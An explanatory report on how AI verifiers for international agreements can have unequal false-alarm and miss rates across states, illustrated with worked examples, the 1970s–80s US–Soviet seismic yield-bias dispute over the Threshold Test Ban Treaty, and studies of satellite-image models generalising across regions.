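# Unequal error rates of AI verifiers across the facilities and data of different states

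## What does it mean for an AI verifier to be less accurate for one state than for another?

An AI verifier is a trained model whose output people use to judge whether a state is complying with an international agreement. It might search satellite images for missile launchers above an agreed limit, or find the few minutes in months of surveillance video when someone moved nuclear material. Like any detector, it makes mistakes, and its error rates may differ between states. A model trained mostly on pictures of American facilities may raise false alarms or miss real violations more often in China than in the United States.

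Verification is much older than these models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses "verification mechanism" for anything that makes one party more confident that the other is keeping the rules, usually by catching breaches. Most experience with verification comes from nuclear weapons, and Baker (2023) divides it by type of treaty in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Under non-proliferation treaties, states declare their nuclear material and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the accounts on site. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, watched each other's missiles and bombers by satellite, and under some treaties also sent inspectors. For bans on nuclear testing, sensor stations detect the waves and airborne particles from an explosion, and analysts work out where it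 happened.

What unequal accuracy means depends on who runs the verifier. AMC Insights (2026), a brief from Uppsala University, describes a dataset of treaties in which only bilateral ones have clauses protecting "national technical means" (a state's own satellites, signals intelligence and seismic arrays). International inspectorates use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that check one another. So in a bilateral treaty each side would probably run its own model on the other, and any gap in accuracy would be between two different verifiers, whereas an inspectorate would run one model on every state.

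So far, AI mostly sorts data for human analysts. The IAEA uses machine learning to flag video of events such as a cask of radioactive material being moved unexpectedly, as C4ISRNET's *Leaders wrestle with a potent mix* (2024) reported. The European Union's nuclear inspectors have trained a similar tool, which can cut the number of events needing close manual review over six months from 700 to 11, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). Morić and Korda (2025) go further in *Inspections without Inspectors*, proposing that the United States and Russia verify limits on their nuclear forces by satellite, with AI helping to count bombers and alerting remote inspectors to unusual activity around warhead stores. Satellite imagery could also help verify an agreement about AI itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI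 Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company announcements with satellite images of data centers in Ajman and Memphis, which do not always match the announcements.

A person still decides. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the summary of a workshop in January 2025, is firm that AI can neither replace analysts and inspectors nor recommend conclusions about a state. But human review does much more about one kind of error than about the other. An analyst who opens a flagged clip can see that nothing was wrong with it. Nobody has a particular reason to open the other 689. (The Joint Research Centre maintains that its tool still spots everything that matters.)

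### False alarms, misses and the threshold

Suppose the verifier gives each case a score, where a case is a site, an event or a document, and raises an alarm whenever the score passes a fixed threshold. A false alarm is a compliant case that the verifier flags. A miss is a violation that it does not flag. Here is an invented state A, with 1,000 examined cases of which 20 are real violations:

| State A | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
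|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 49 (false alarms) | 931 | 980 |
| Violation | 16 | 4 (misses) | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant cases flagged, 49 out of 980, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of violations not flagged, 4 out of 20, or 20%. Each rate is calculated within one row of the table. People often read down the "Alarm" column instead, which gives the predictive value of an alarm. This is the share of alarms that are real, 16 out of 65, or about a quarter. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of examined cases that are real violations (2% here). With 2 violations per thousand cases instead of 20, about 3% of alarms would be real at the same error rates.

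Some verifiers only count things, and compliance is judged later, so their errors are a little harder to classify. New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, capped deployed warheads at 1,550 and counted each bomber as one warhead. A model that overlooks ten bombers lowers a state's total by ten, but this is a miss in the sense used here only if the true total is over the limit and the lowered total is not.

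Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. It is the usual suspected cause when a verifier is less accurate for one state, but it doesn't always change error rates. If state B paints its roofs green and the model ignores roof color, the data shift but the error rates stay the same. Error rates can also differ without any shift, when one state's violations are harder to see.

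### Two states, one threshold

Now give the scores a shape. In state A, compliant cases score along a normal curve (the familiar bell shape) with mean 0, violations along another with mean 2.5, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 1.645. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Then

- the false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(1.645 − 0), or 5.0%;
- the miss rate is Φ(1.645 − 2.5) = Φ(−0.855), or 19.6%.

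These are the rates behind the table above.

Suppose next that everything in state B scores 0.5 higher. Perhaps B puts tall fences around all its industrial plants, innocent or not, and the model has learned to associate tall fences with secrecy. B's compliant cases now center on 0.5 and its violations on 3.0. At the same threshold B gets 12.6% false alarms and 8.8% misses. One rate went up and the other came down, which is the mark of a score shift: one state's cases all score higher or lower than the other's. The verifier tells B's violations from B's compliant cases exactly as well as it does A's. It has put them on a displaced scale, and a threshold of 2.145 for B would give B both of A's error rates. (Whether A and B would ever agree to different thresholds is a political matter.)

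In the other case, the added 0.5 is removed and B's violations have mean 1.5 instead of 2.5. This could happen if B builds its prohibited plants to look much like its ordinary ones. B's false-alarm rate at the old threshold is 5.0%, the same as A's, but its miss rate is 55.8%. Lowering B's threshold to 0.645 brings the miss rate back to 19.6% but raises the false-alarm rate to 26%. This is a loss of separation, meaning that the verifier distinguishes compliant from violating cases less well in B, and no threshold gives B both of A's error rates.

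| | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms per 980 compliant | Misses per 20 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 1.645 | 5.0% | 19.6% | 49 | 4 |
| B, all scores 0.5 higher | 1.645 | 12.6% | 8.8% | 124 | 2 |
| Same B, own threshold | 2.145 | 5.0% | 19.6% | 49 | 4 |
| B, violations at mean 1.5 | 1.645 | 5.0% | 55.8% | 49 | 11 |
| Same B, own threshold | 0.645 | 26.0% | 19.6% | 254 | 4 |

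Someone who knows both of B's error rates can tell which problem B has. The false-alarm rate fixes how far the threshold lies above the compliant mean on the score scale, and the missed-violation rate fixes how far the violation mean lies above the threshold. For A, these distances are 1.645 and 0.855, which add up to 2.5. For the B with raised scores, they are 1.145 and 1.355, which also add up to 2.5, so the two means are as far apart as they are for A. For the B with hard-to-see violations, they are 1.645 and −0.145, which add up to only 1.5. This method assumes normal curves of equal width. Real scores fit that assumption less neatly, and a real gap in accuracy can easily come from both problems.

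Comparing the verifier's accuracy across states takes more than one error rate, but in practice only one may be available, because known violations are much rarer than compliant sites. Baker finds at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty. An auditor who tested the verifier only on compliant sites would measure a 5% false alarm rate in both A and the second B, and would report that it treats the two states alike.

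Lower accuracy for B can harm either B or A, depending on the cause. With the score shift, it mainly harms B, which has to answer 124 unfounded suspicions where A answers 49. B's violations also get caught more often, but B can hardly complain about that in public. With the loss of separation, A has the grievance, because B gets no extra false alarms as long as the threshold stays the same, and the poor accuracy helps B if it means to cheat.

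### Where a gap comes from

The examples below show mechanisms that could shift scores in this way. Most come from outside treaty verification, and none is a measurement of error rates in two states.

The simplest reason for a verifier to be less accurate for one state is a shortage of training examples from that state. *Aperture* (2026), on recognizing facilities in satellite images, includes a collection of 800 sites in India, the United States and China. It has 52 American nuclear power plants, 15 Chinese and 7 Indian. A model trained on that collection would have only seven Indian plants to learn from, and more diligent collecting would not help much, because India has few such plants to photograph. A state can also have no training examples at all. The detector in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020) was trained on 101 missile sites, all of them in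 China, and tested on another part of China. Good results there would not show how well it works in a country that arranges its launchers differently.

Countries build data centers differently. The research group Epoch AI finds AI data centers partly through satellite images, and its *Methodology* lists the electrical substation as one of three features that together distinguish a data center from a warehouse. In the United States, a substation usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on top. In China, a rectangular building often covers it. A model that had learned to recognize only American substations could therefore miss one of the three features at a Chinese data center.

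The ground also differs between states. One radar technique that Morić and Korda recommend can reveal vehicle tracks by detecting changes in the returning signal between two satellite passes. Compacted sand gives a steady signal when undisturbed and shows disturbance clearly, while other materials do both less well. If one state's storage sites stand on sand and the other's do not, the verifier will be worse at telling disturbed ground from undisturbed ground in the second state because of physics alone, however carefully its training data were chosen. Similarly, rock weakens seismic waves more in some regions than in others, and the United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over how this affected estimates of the size of Soviet nuclear tests.

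Training labels can also make a verifier less accurate for one state than for another. A model learns from the labels analysts give each image, so if all the analysts work for one state, it will learn their misreadings of the other state's equipment. Trained people do make such mistakes. Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It corrected the estimate after learning what the equipment was. Epoch can often consult permits for sites in the United States, but a wrong label for a rival state's closed facility might stay in the training set permanently.

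Verifiers know more about some states because those states are easier to observe, partly for legal reasons. Baker notes that inspectors investigate suspect sites much more often in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens the IAEA's access. Those states will therefore supply more checked cases, both innocent and guilty, for any model to learn from.

Finally, a state can create the gap in accuracy on purpose. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, names manipulated satellite imagery among the risks of using AI for safeguards. More crudely, and without forging anything, a state that expects a model to learn from this year's images could park heavy trucks outside its storage bunkers all year so that the model learns to treat trucks there as normal. The seven concealment prohibitions in the AMC Insights dataset would not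 settle the matter, because all of them are bilateral.

### Unequal rates and biased intentions

Diplomats will probably call these differences in accuracy "bias", a word with two senses that are easy to confuse. Blanchard and Bruun (2024) distinguish them in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a background paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In the neutral sense, a system is biased if it leans toward some environment or characteristic, as when a self-driving car trained in London drives better there. In the value-laden sense, bias means treating a group of people unfairly. States that raise the subject in talks on military AI mostly mean the second. Unequal error rates between states are bias in the neutral sense, but deciding whether they are also unfair requires a further argument about which rates ought to be equal.

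Blanchard and Bruun trace bias in military AI to society, development and use. They are concerned with harm to people in war, so applying their scheme to treaty verification is an inference, but it carries over fairly well. Society shapes what gets into the data. A system meant to recognize protected civilian buildings might take Western church architecture as the model for all of them. Even accurate records can mislead, because they will contain more targets from regions that intelligence services have watched more closely. A verifier trained on such records would get most of its examples of suspicious activity from the state that has been under suspicion the longest.

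Developers then choose which labels to use and which proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for what they want to know. Bruun and Bo, also of SIPRI, give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of an enemy fighter in a place where migrant workers commonly use them. A model can also be used in conditions that its designers did not plan for. Blanchard and Bruun call the result transfer-context bias, which is a harmful effect of the distribution shift described above. An example is a threat-detection tool that was trained in the countryside and is then used in a city.

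The gaps in these examples can arise without anyone intending them. Blanchard and Bruun write that a system can reproduce society's biases despite its developers' best intentions, and Bruun and Bo say that bias in military AI is often unintentional. The IAEA workshop summary groups "errors, prejudices, and distortions" in training data as data bias. That makes sense for an engineer, who has to deal with all of them, but whether a gap was intended matters a great deal to two rival governments. State B can count cases to show that the verifier flags 12.6% of its compliant sites and 5% of A's, but it would need evidence about A's analysts to show that they wanted that result. If somebody did intend the gap, it may have been the inspected state, with its trucks outside the bunkers, while the people who built the model acted in good faith.

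## Has a verifier calibrated on one state's data misjudged another before?

Yes, although the best-documented case did not involve AI. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned them from conducting underground nuclear tests with a yield (energy released) above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves, using a formula fitted mainly to its own tests in Nevada. The formula made Soviet explosions look several times larger than they were. For most of the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, while seismologists, some of them government employees, said the formula was at fault.

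The dispute was only about the size of the explosions. Nobody doubted that they had happened, because seismic stations all over the world can detect a 150-kiloton explosion. The estimated yield worked as a score, and an estimate far enough above 150 kilotons worked as an alarm.

### From a seismogram to a yield

An underground explosion sends out several kinds of seismic wave. The fastest is the P wave, a compression that passes through the body of the Earth much as sound passes through air, and distant stations can pick it up even from small explosions. American analysts turned P waves into yields in two steps, as van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain. They first read a magnitude off each station's record and averaged the results:

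mb = log10(A/T) + C

Here A is the largest movement of the ground in the first few seconds, in nanometers, T is the length in seconds of one cycle of the wave at that point, and C compensates for the distance between explosion and station. Then they converted the average magnitude into a yield Y, in kilotons, through

mb = a + b log10(Y) + bias correction

The constants a and b came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, whose yields the United States already knew. The government's exact values for the constants are classified. The bias correction allows for differences between test sites in how well the ground carries the waves, and for years the United States set it at zero.

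Zero was badly wrong for the Soviet Union. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that the North American and Pacific plates are still deforming the ground around the Nevada test site, and that the rock deep beneath it is unusually hot and possibly partly molten. Hot rock absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold, solid rock that transmits P waves strongly. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore produced a stronger signal than an equal one in Nevada, and the formula gave a higher estimate of its yield.

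The French tests did not prevent this, because the rock under the French site in Algeria is also hot. They must have looked like a useful broadening of the data, since they came from another continent and another country's weapons program.

The United States also had a warning from one of its own tests, nine years before the treaty. In 1965 it set off Longshot on the Alaskan island of Amchitka, where the rock is more like Kazakhstan's. The Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the announced 80. This showed that the formula was specific to Nevada, even for American bombs.

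### One magnitude, four yields

Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published a version of the conversion for large explosions, based on declassified Nevada yields. (Jack Evernden was a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey and Gerald Marsh a defense analyst at Argonne National Laboratory.) It is

log10(Y) = 1.25 mb − 4.95

To use it on a Soviet test, an analyst first subtracts the bias from the measured magnitude. For the largest Soviet tests under the treaty, which had magnitudes of about 6.2, this gives the following.

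| Bias subtracted | Corrected mb | log10(Y) | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.20 | 2.80 | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 6.00 | 2.55 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 5.85 | 2.36 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 5.75 | 2.24 | 173 kilotons |

Every row uses the same measurement. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, each extra 0.1 of bias divides the estimated yield by about 1.33. A few tenths of a magnitude unit could therefore decide whether the Soviet Union appeared to have tested at four times the treaty's limit or barely above it.

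Seismologists could work out the bias without knowing any Soviet yields. Explosions also produce Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and mostly avoid the hot rock deep below. Evernden and Marsh calculated the yields of 33 Soviet explosions twice, once from Rayleigh waves and once from P waves with the uncorrected Nevada formula. The P-wave yields were three to four times larger. Assuming a bias of 0.2 was too small a correction to make the two sets agree. They agreed with a bias of 0.35 for the Soviet Union's Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

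This check can mislead because an explosion can release stress already stored in the surrounding rock, which adds surface waves. In *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (1984), Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University dealt with this by calibrating only on explosions that had released little stress. They still found a large bias, and they estimated that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons.

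Other evidence pointed the same way. P waves that cross hot rock arrive late as well as weak, and Soviet bulletins had been publishing arrival times at Semipalatinsk for decades. From these, Evernden had estimated a bias of 0.45. A method based on the frequencies in the P waves gave 0.35. There was even a check from outside seismology. US intelligence had estimated, from non-seismic evidence, that the warheads on new Soviet missiles had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. Five large Soviet tests shortly before the treaty took effect looked like tests of those warheads, but with a bias of 0.2 they came out at 600 to 800 kilotons, a size for which the Soviet Union had no known use. With 0.35 they came out at 400 to 500. (This assumes that the Soviets tested the warheads at full yield.)

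The bias thus distorted American assessments of both the Soviet arsenal and Soviet compliance. Evernden and Marsh put the combined yield of all Soviet underground tests at 59 megatons without corrections and 19 megatons with the right ones.

Their own best estimate was still a little awkward for the Soviet Union, because even with a bias of 0.45 the largest tests since 1978 averaged about 175 kilotons. They expected the explanation to lie in details such as rock type or small errors in the curve. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, largely bore them out. (Shagan River is the part of the Semipalatinsk site where the largest tests under the treaty took place.) Sykes derived a formula for Shagan River itself,

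mb = 4.483 + 0.787 log10(Y)

which turns a magnitude of 6.2 into about 152 kilotons. Part of the difference is probably that most American tests were in softer rock than Shagan River's. Softer rock weakens the signal at its source, before the hot mantle weakens it further, and Sykes put the combined effect at 0.4 to 0.5 magnitude units.

### The correction of 1977

The treaty's 150-kiloton limit took effect in spring 1976. The Air Force Technical Applications Center, which runs the American seismic network for monitoring test bans, promptly began reporting Soviet yields well above the limit. The Carter administration protested in private, and the Soviet government rejected the charge.

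In 1977 the center's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a bias correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data supported. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel wanted to be relatively sure of never underestimating a Soviet explosion. Evernden and Marsh, who give the correction as 0.2, attribute it to "bureaucratic fiat". They say the evidence supported at least 0.40 at Semipalatinsk, and complain that the government never gave its reasons.

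*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, gives the opposite account of the politics. It says the Carter White House ordered the intelligence agencies to adopt the new method to avoid challenging the Soviet Union. The two sides roughly agree on how much the change lowered yield estimates. Correcting for a bias of 0.2 divides them by about 1.8, and the Heritage Foundation complained that the change had cut them roughly in half.

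The panel had a reason to be cautious. If it had chosen too large a correction, Soviet explosions would have looked smaller than they were, and a Soviet government that guessed this could have tested above the limit unnoticed. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this the only kind of measurement error that a cheater could exploit. The panel therefore guarded against missed violations, which led to more false alarms.

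If the true bias was 0.4 and analysts subtracted only 0.2, their yield estimates would be 1.78 times too high on average. A legal explosion of 150 kilotons would typically be estimated at 267 kilotons, and anything above about 84 kilotons would typically appear to be a violation. Suppose also that the estimates had random error of the size the government officially assumed (a "factor of two", explained below), and that analysts raised an alarm whenever an estimate exceeded 150 kilotons.

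| | Bias of 0.4 subtracted | Bias of 0.2 subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test of 120 kilotons: chance of a false alarm | 26% | 84% |
| Illegal test of 200 kilotons: chance of a miss | 21% | 0.7% |

These percentages are only an illustration, because the real analysts had no such mechanical rule, but they show the pattern of a score shift. Applying half the correction nearly eliminated the misses at 200 kilotons and turned most large legal tests into suspected violations. Van der Vink and Paine blame this half correction for the accusations that followed, which the executive branch repeated from 1981 until 1990. A presidential report of March 1987, for example, found that "a number of tests constitute a likely violation" of Soviet legal obligations.

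### What "a factor of two" meant

Officials described the seismic method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that if the Soviet Union set off exactly 150 kilotons, 95% of estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and more than half between 118 and 190. The Nixon and Ford administrations had known about this uncertainty and accepted it. They reasoned that they would detect a sustained program of testing above the limit, and that the Soviet Union would gain little from a single test that went undetected because of the uncertainty.

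The Reagan administration did not find it acceptable. In 1987 Robert Barker, the Defense Department official who led the American side in talks on testing, told the Senate that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300. That is possible but very unlikely, since the Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300-kiloton explosion has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below. The chance of this happening twice in a row is about 1 in 1,600, and three times about 1 in 64,000. A cheater also can't choose the direction of the error, and a 300-kiloton test is as likely to be measured above 600 as below 150.

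Random error can also make an honest state appear to cheat. The same office calculated that if the Soviet Union had fired 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, there was a 92% chance that at least one would be measured at 225 kilotons or more. Anyone who judged the tests one at a time would very likely have wrongly found a flagrant violation.

Much of the factor of two, however, came from uncertainty about the bias for Soviet sites, which analysts had covered by widening the random range. Averaging reduces random error but not bias. If three independent methods are each accurate to within a factor of two, their average is accurate to within a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. But if all the estimates use the same wrong correction, adding a thousand seismic stations will only narrow the spread of estimates around the wrong yield. To remove the bias, the United States needed calibration shots,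 meaning explosions of known yield at the Soviet site.

The Office of Technology Assessment compared deciding when an estimate above 150 kilotons is a violation to enforcing a speed limit. An estimate of 160 kilotons is like a radar reading of 58.7 miles per hour where the limit is 55, and police don't write tickets for that. They do at 65, and by this standard an estimate would have to be about 180 to 190 kilotons to show that a violation had likely taken place.

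The treaty also allowed some leeway because weapon designers can't predict exactly how large an explosion will be. The two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. The "whoops" clause, as people called it, excused a true yield that was accidentally slightly too high, but it did not cover a legal yield that the other side had measured wrongly.

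### Did the Soviet Union cheat?

The Heritage Foundation argued that the Soviet Union had cheated, and its argument did not depend on Nevada. Explosions at the same site send their waves through the same rock, so analysts can compare their sizes whatever the bias is. Within a year of the 1977 correction, the largest explosions at Shagan River nearly doubled in size. If the earlier ones had been at the limit, the later ones were at about 300 kilotons. If the later ones were at the limit, the Soviet Union had spent almost three years testing at no more than half of what the treaty allowed, while it was introducing a new series of missiles. The Foundation thought that this "strains credulity". It counted 15 tests since 1978 that appeared to be substantially over the limit.

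This is a good argument, and the increase was real. In Evernden and Marsh's data, the highest magnitudes rose from 5.8 just after the treaty took effect to 6.2 a few years later, which would mean the yield more than doubled. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that testing at the site had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and reported speculation that the Soviets had moved their high-yield tests there from Novaya Zemlya.

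Sykes's later estimates make the supposedly incredible alternative look ordinary. He estimated that the Soviet Union set off only three explosions between 120 and 400 kilotons across all its test sites from 1970 to June 1979, all at Shagan River in 1972 and 1973. It had seldom tested just below 150 kilotons even when it was free to, so a few more years without such tests needed no special explanation.

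There is also positive evidence of compliance. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about the same number came out above the limit. I would expect that result if both states were testing up to the limit and the errors were random.

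The distribution of Soviet yields fits this too. Sykes found a cluster of Soviet tests near 138 kilotons, and American tests also clustered slightly below 150, as they would if both states were testing close to the same limit. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, concluded from statistical studies that the Soviets were observing a yield limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

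The people who argued for compliance were not independent of one another. Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Sykes sat on its advisory panel. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations around the Soviet test site. Livermore's conclusion deserves extra weight because a weapons laboratory had little reason to favor the Soviet Union. The evidence also does not prove that every test was legal. Sykes's average estimates for five tests between 1976 and mid-1988 ranged from 157 to 170 kilotons. He considered all of them consistent with compliance, but could not rule out that some had exceeded the limit by up to 10%.

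The administration long maintained that the Soviet Union was likely violating the treaty. In June 1988 William Burns, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Congress that the evidence for likely violations had become stronger. Asked to explain, he replied that the United States wanted to be able to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt and could not yet do so, which was "why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating the treaty". By this reasoning, a less accurate American method would make Soviet violations seem more likely. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the charge of "likely" violations and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" that a number of tests had exceeded the limit.

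### Calibration data, twelve years late

The treaty's negotiators had foreseen the calibration problem in 1974. The protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two tests from every geophysically distinct testing area, along with information about the geology, and to test only at designated sites. But the exchange was to follow ratification, which the Senate put off partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields well enough, a doubt the data would have reduced. The two governments exchanged the data in June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect.

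The Heritage Foundation thought that exchanging calibration data might make matters worse, because the Soviet Union could lie. If it had declared a 150-kiloton calibration shot to be 75 kilotons, American analysts would have adjusted their formula to fit, and every later estimate would have been half the true yield. A 300-kiloton test would then have looked legal. The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that many experts questioned the value of data that nobody could check.

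Soviet scientists published the yields of a number of old tests in 1989, and Sykes later found a way to check them. He fitted a formula without them, using explosions elsewhere in the world and correcting each for the rock beneath its site. The Soviet figures lay close to the fitted line, so they were probably about right.

The United States also turned down chances to collect its own data. In 1979 it proposed putting a seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk. The Soviets accepted, but the United States then backed out, citing controls on technology exports after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. In 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 stations inside the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea while Barker was telling the Senate that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet explosions. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the administration was using doubts about verification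 to delay a complete test ban, which it opposed. They were advocates in that dispute, but they quote a former Reagan official, Frank Gaffney, who described much the same strategy in 1988.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and they estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The administration expected the estimates to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites.

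CORRTEX had a problem similar to the Nevada one, because analysts converted the speed of the shock wave into a yield with a formula based on American tests. The promised accuracy applied only to types of rock in which the United States had tested, which van der Vink and Paine note officials often left out in public. In one example from the Office of Technology Assessment, the formula gave between 30% and 82% of the true yield of a small explosion in alluvium, or loose sediment, using measurements from an older cable system. For a test near 150 kilotons, misjudging the distance to the bomb by one meter also changes the result by about 50 kilotons. The office concluded that seismic methods could do about as well as CORRTEX after calibration at the Soviet site.

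In 1988 the two governments tried out both methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment. Each set off an explosion with an agreed yield of 100 to 150 kilotons at its own test site and let the other side's specialists measure it there.

The Soviet explosion took place on September 14. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated its yield from P waves and surface waves, using calibration curves from earlier work, and got 113 kilotons. The *New York Times* reported on-site measurements of 115 kilotons by the American team and 122 by the Soviet team, so the seismic estimate was within 8% of both. Under Sykes's formula for Shagan River, an explosion of 118 kilotons has a magnitude of about 6.1. Evernden and Marsh's Nevada formula, with the 1977 correction of 0.2, converts that magnitude to nearly 280 kilotons, an apparent violation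 by a wide margin.

According to the *Washington Post*, CORRTEX measured the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The State Department still declared the test "in conformity" with the treaty. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations, which American specialists had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, within the limit. The State Department may well have been right, since with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 kilotons is compatible with a true yield of about 125. But Soviet tests with readings slightly over the limit had not received the same benefit of the doubt.

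These are press figures for one explosion on each side, and the official yields were still classified when Sykes wrote in 1991. The close agreement on the Soviet test could be partly luck, but it is still the most direct check of the bias correction because people measured the yield at the test site. The Senate consented to ratification in September 1990, after the two governments negotiated new verification protocols.

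### What carries over to trained models

The Nevada formula had two fitted constants and a modern image model may have billions, but both depend on the conditions under which their data were collected. An AI verifier's developers could easily repeat the mistake with the French tests by adding data from a third country that happens to resemble their own. They could also look for an equivalent of Longshot, a domestic site that differs from most of the training data and whose true status they know.

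The correction for seismic bias carries over less well to AI verifiers. The seismic bias had a known physical cause, and seismologists could measure it in several ways without Soviet help and then subtract it. If an image model flags too many Chinese factories, there may be no single quantity to subtract, and no alternative measurement that avoids the bias as the Rayleigh wave did. Subtraction also corrects only a shift in scores, not a loss of separation between the scores of violating and compliant sites. A state can also change how its factories look, whereas the Soviet Union could not change the temperature of the rock under Nevada or Kazakhstan.

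One correction per state was too coarse, even though the bias had a physical cause. Sykes found that the bias differed by 0.145 magnitude units between the southwest and northeast of Shagan River. By his formula, that difference changes the estimated yield by about half. A trained model could likewise be accurate for a state's power plants and inaccurate for its ports, and an average for the whole state would hide this.

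The government was also slow to correct the bias. Evernden and a colleague had demonstrated it by 1971, but the government did not accept a correction until 1977, and then accepted only half the correction. The agency that ran the verifier decided how much of its error to admit. The Soviet Union and outside seismologists could still dispute the result, because they had their own seismic records and could redo the calculation. A state accused on the basis of a secret model's output would be unable to check the result this way.

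## How much worse do satellite-image models perform on countries they saw little of in training?

Satellite-image models usually perform 10 to 30 percentage points worse on countries they saw little of in training than models trained there do, though the published range is wide and a few results show the opposite. The seismologists could trace their error to hot rock under Nevada, but errors in image models rarely have a single cause, so researchers measure the gap by training a model in one place and testing it in another. The models in these experiments sort pictures of land, buildings and factories into types, and none of them judged compliance with a treaty.

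### One continent at a time

Hu, Robinson and Dilkina (2021) ran the simplest test of this in *Model Generalization in Deep Learning Applications for Land Cover Mapping*. They took about 180,000 satellite image patches, each 2.56 kilometers on a side, and trained a separate neural network on each of six continents. Each network had to label every pixel as one of eight kinds of land cover, such as dense forest, built-up land or water. On average, the networks labeled 68% of pixels correctly in held-out scenes from their own continent and 52% on the other continents.

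| Trained on | Tested in Africa | Tested in Europe | Tested in North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 64% | 42% | 47% |
| Europe | 51% | 79% | 61% |
| North America | 55% | 67% | 53% |

The network trained in Europe scored 28 points lower in Africa than in Europe. (The paper's text gives different figures for this pair, 71% and 42%, but nearly the same drop.) Training on a different continent explains only about half of that drop, because even the network trained in Africa scored only 64% there.

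The North American network scored higher on four other continents than on North America. That is probably a quirk of the test, since its North American score comes from about 11 scenes and accuracy varied a lot from scene to scene. The labels were also rough, because they came from a map with a 500-meter grid that is only about 81% accurate. The average drop is believable, but the figure for any one pair of continents is unreliable.

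### Harder places and unfamiliar places

A model trained on European images may do badly on American ones because its training included few like them, or because they are harder for any model. To tell which, *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests of how well models perform on data unlike their training data, keeps the test images fixed and changes only the training images.

In one of its tests, a model has to find the heads of wheat in overhead photographs of fields. A model trained in Europe scored 77% on images held back from the same European sets of photographs and about 50% on images from North America and Australia. When images from the test fields replaced some of the European training images, the score on the remaining test images rose to 63%. So roughly half of the gap came from the model's unfamiliarity with the test fields, and the rest came from those images being harder. The part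 due to unfamiliarity varied within countries, from 19 to 31 points across six sets of photographs from the United States and from 2 to 18 across three from Mexico.

The satellite test in *WILDS* uses a dataset called Functional Map of the World. The model classifies each image as one of 62 kinds of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. It trains on images from 2002 to 2013, and the final test uses images from 2016 to 2018. *WILDS* reports accuracy in the worst of five world regions, which is the counterpart of worst-state error. The standard model scored 32.3% on this measure, compared with 48.6% when its training included images from the later years. The 16-point difference therefore mixes the effects of place and time.

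*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that models generally perform worst on images from Africa, even though the training data contains fewer images from Oceania. The number of training images from each region is therefore not enough to predict where a model will fail.

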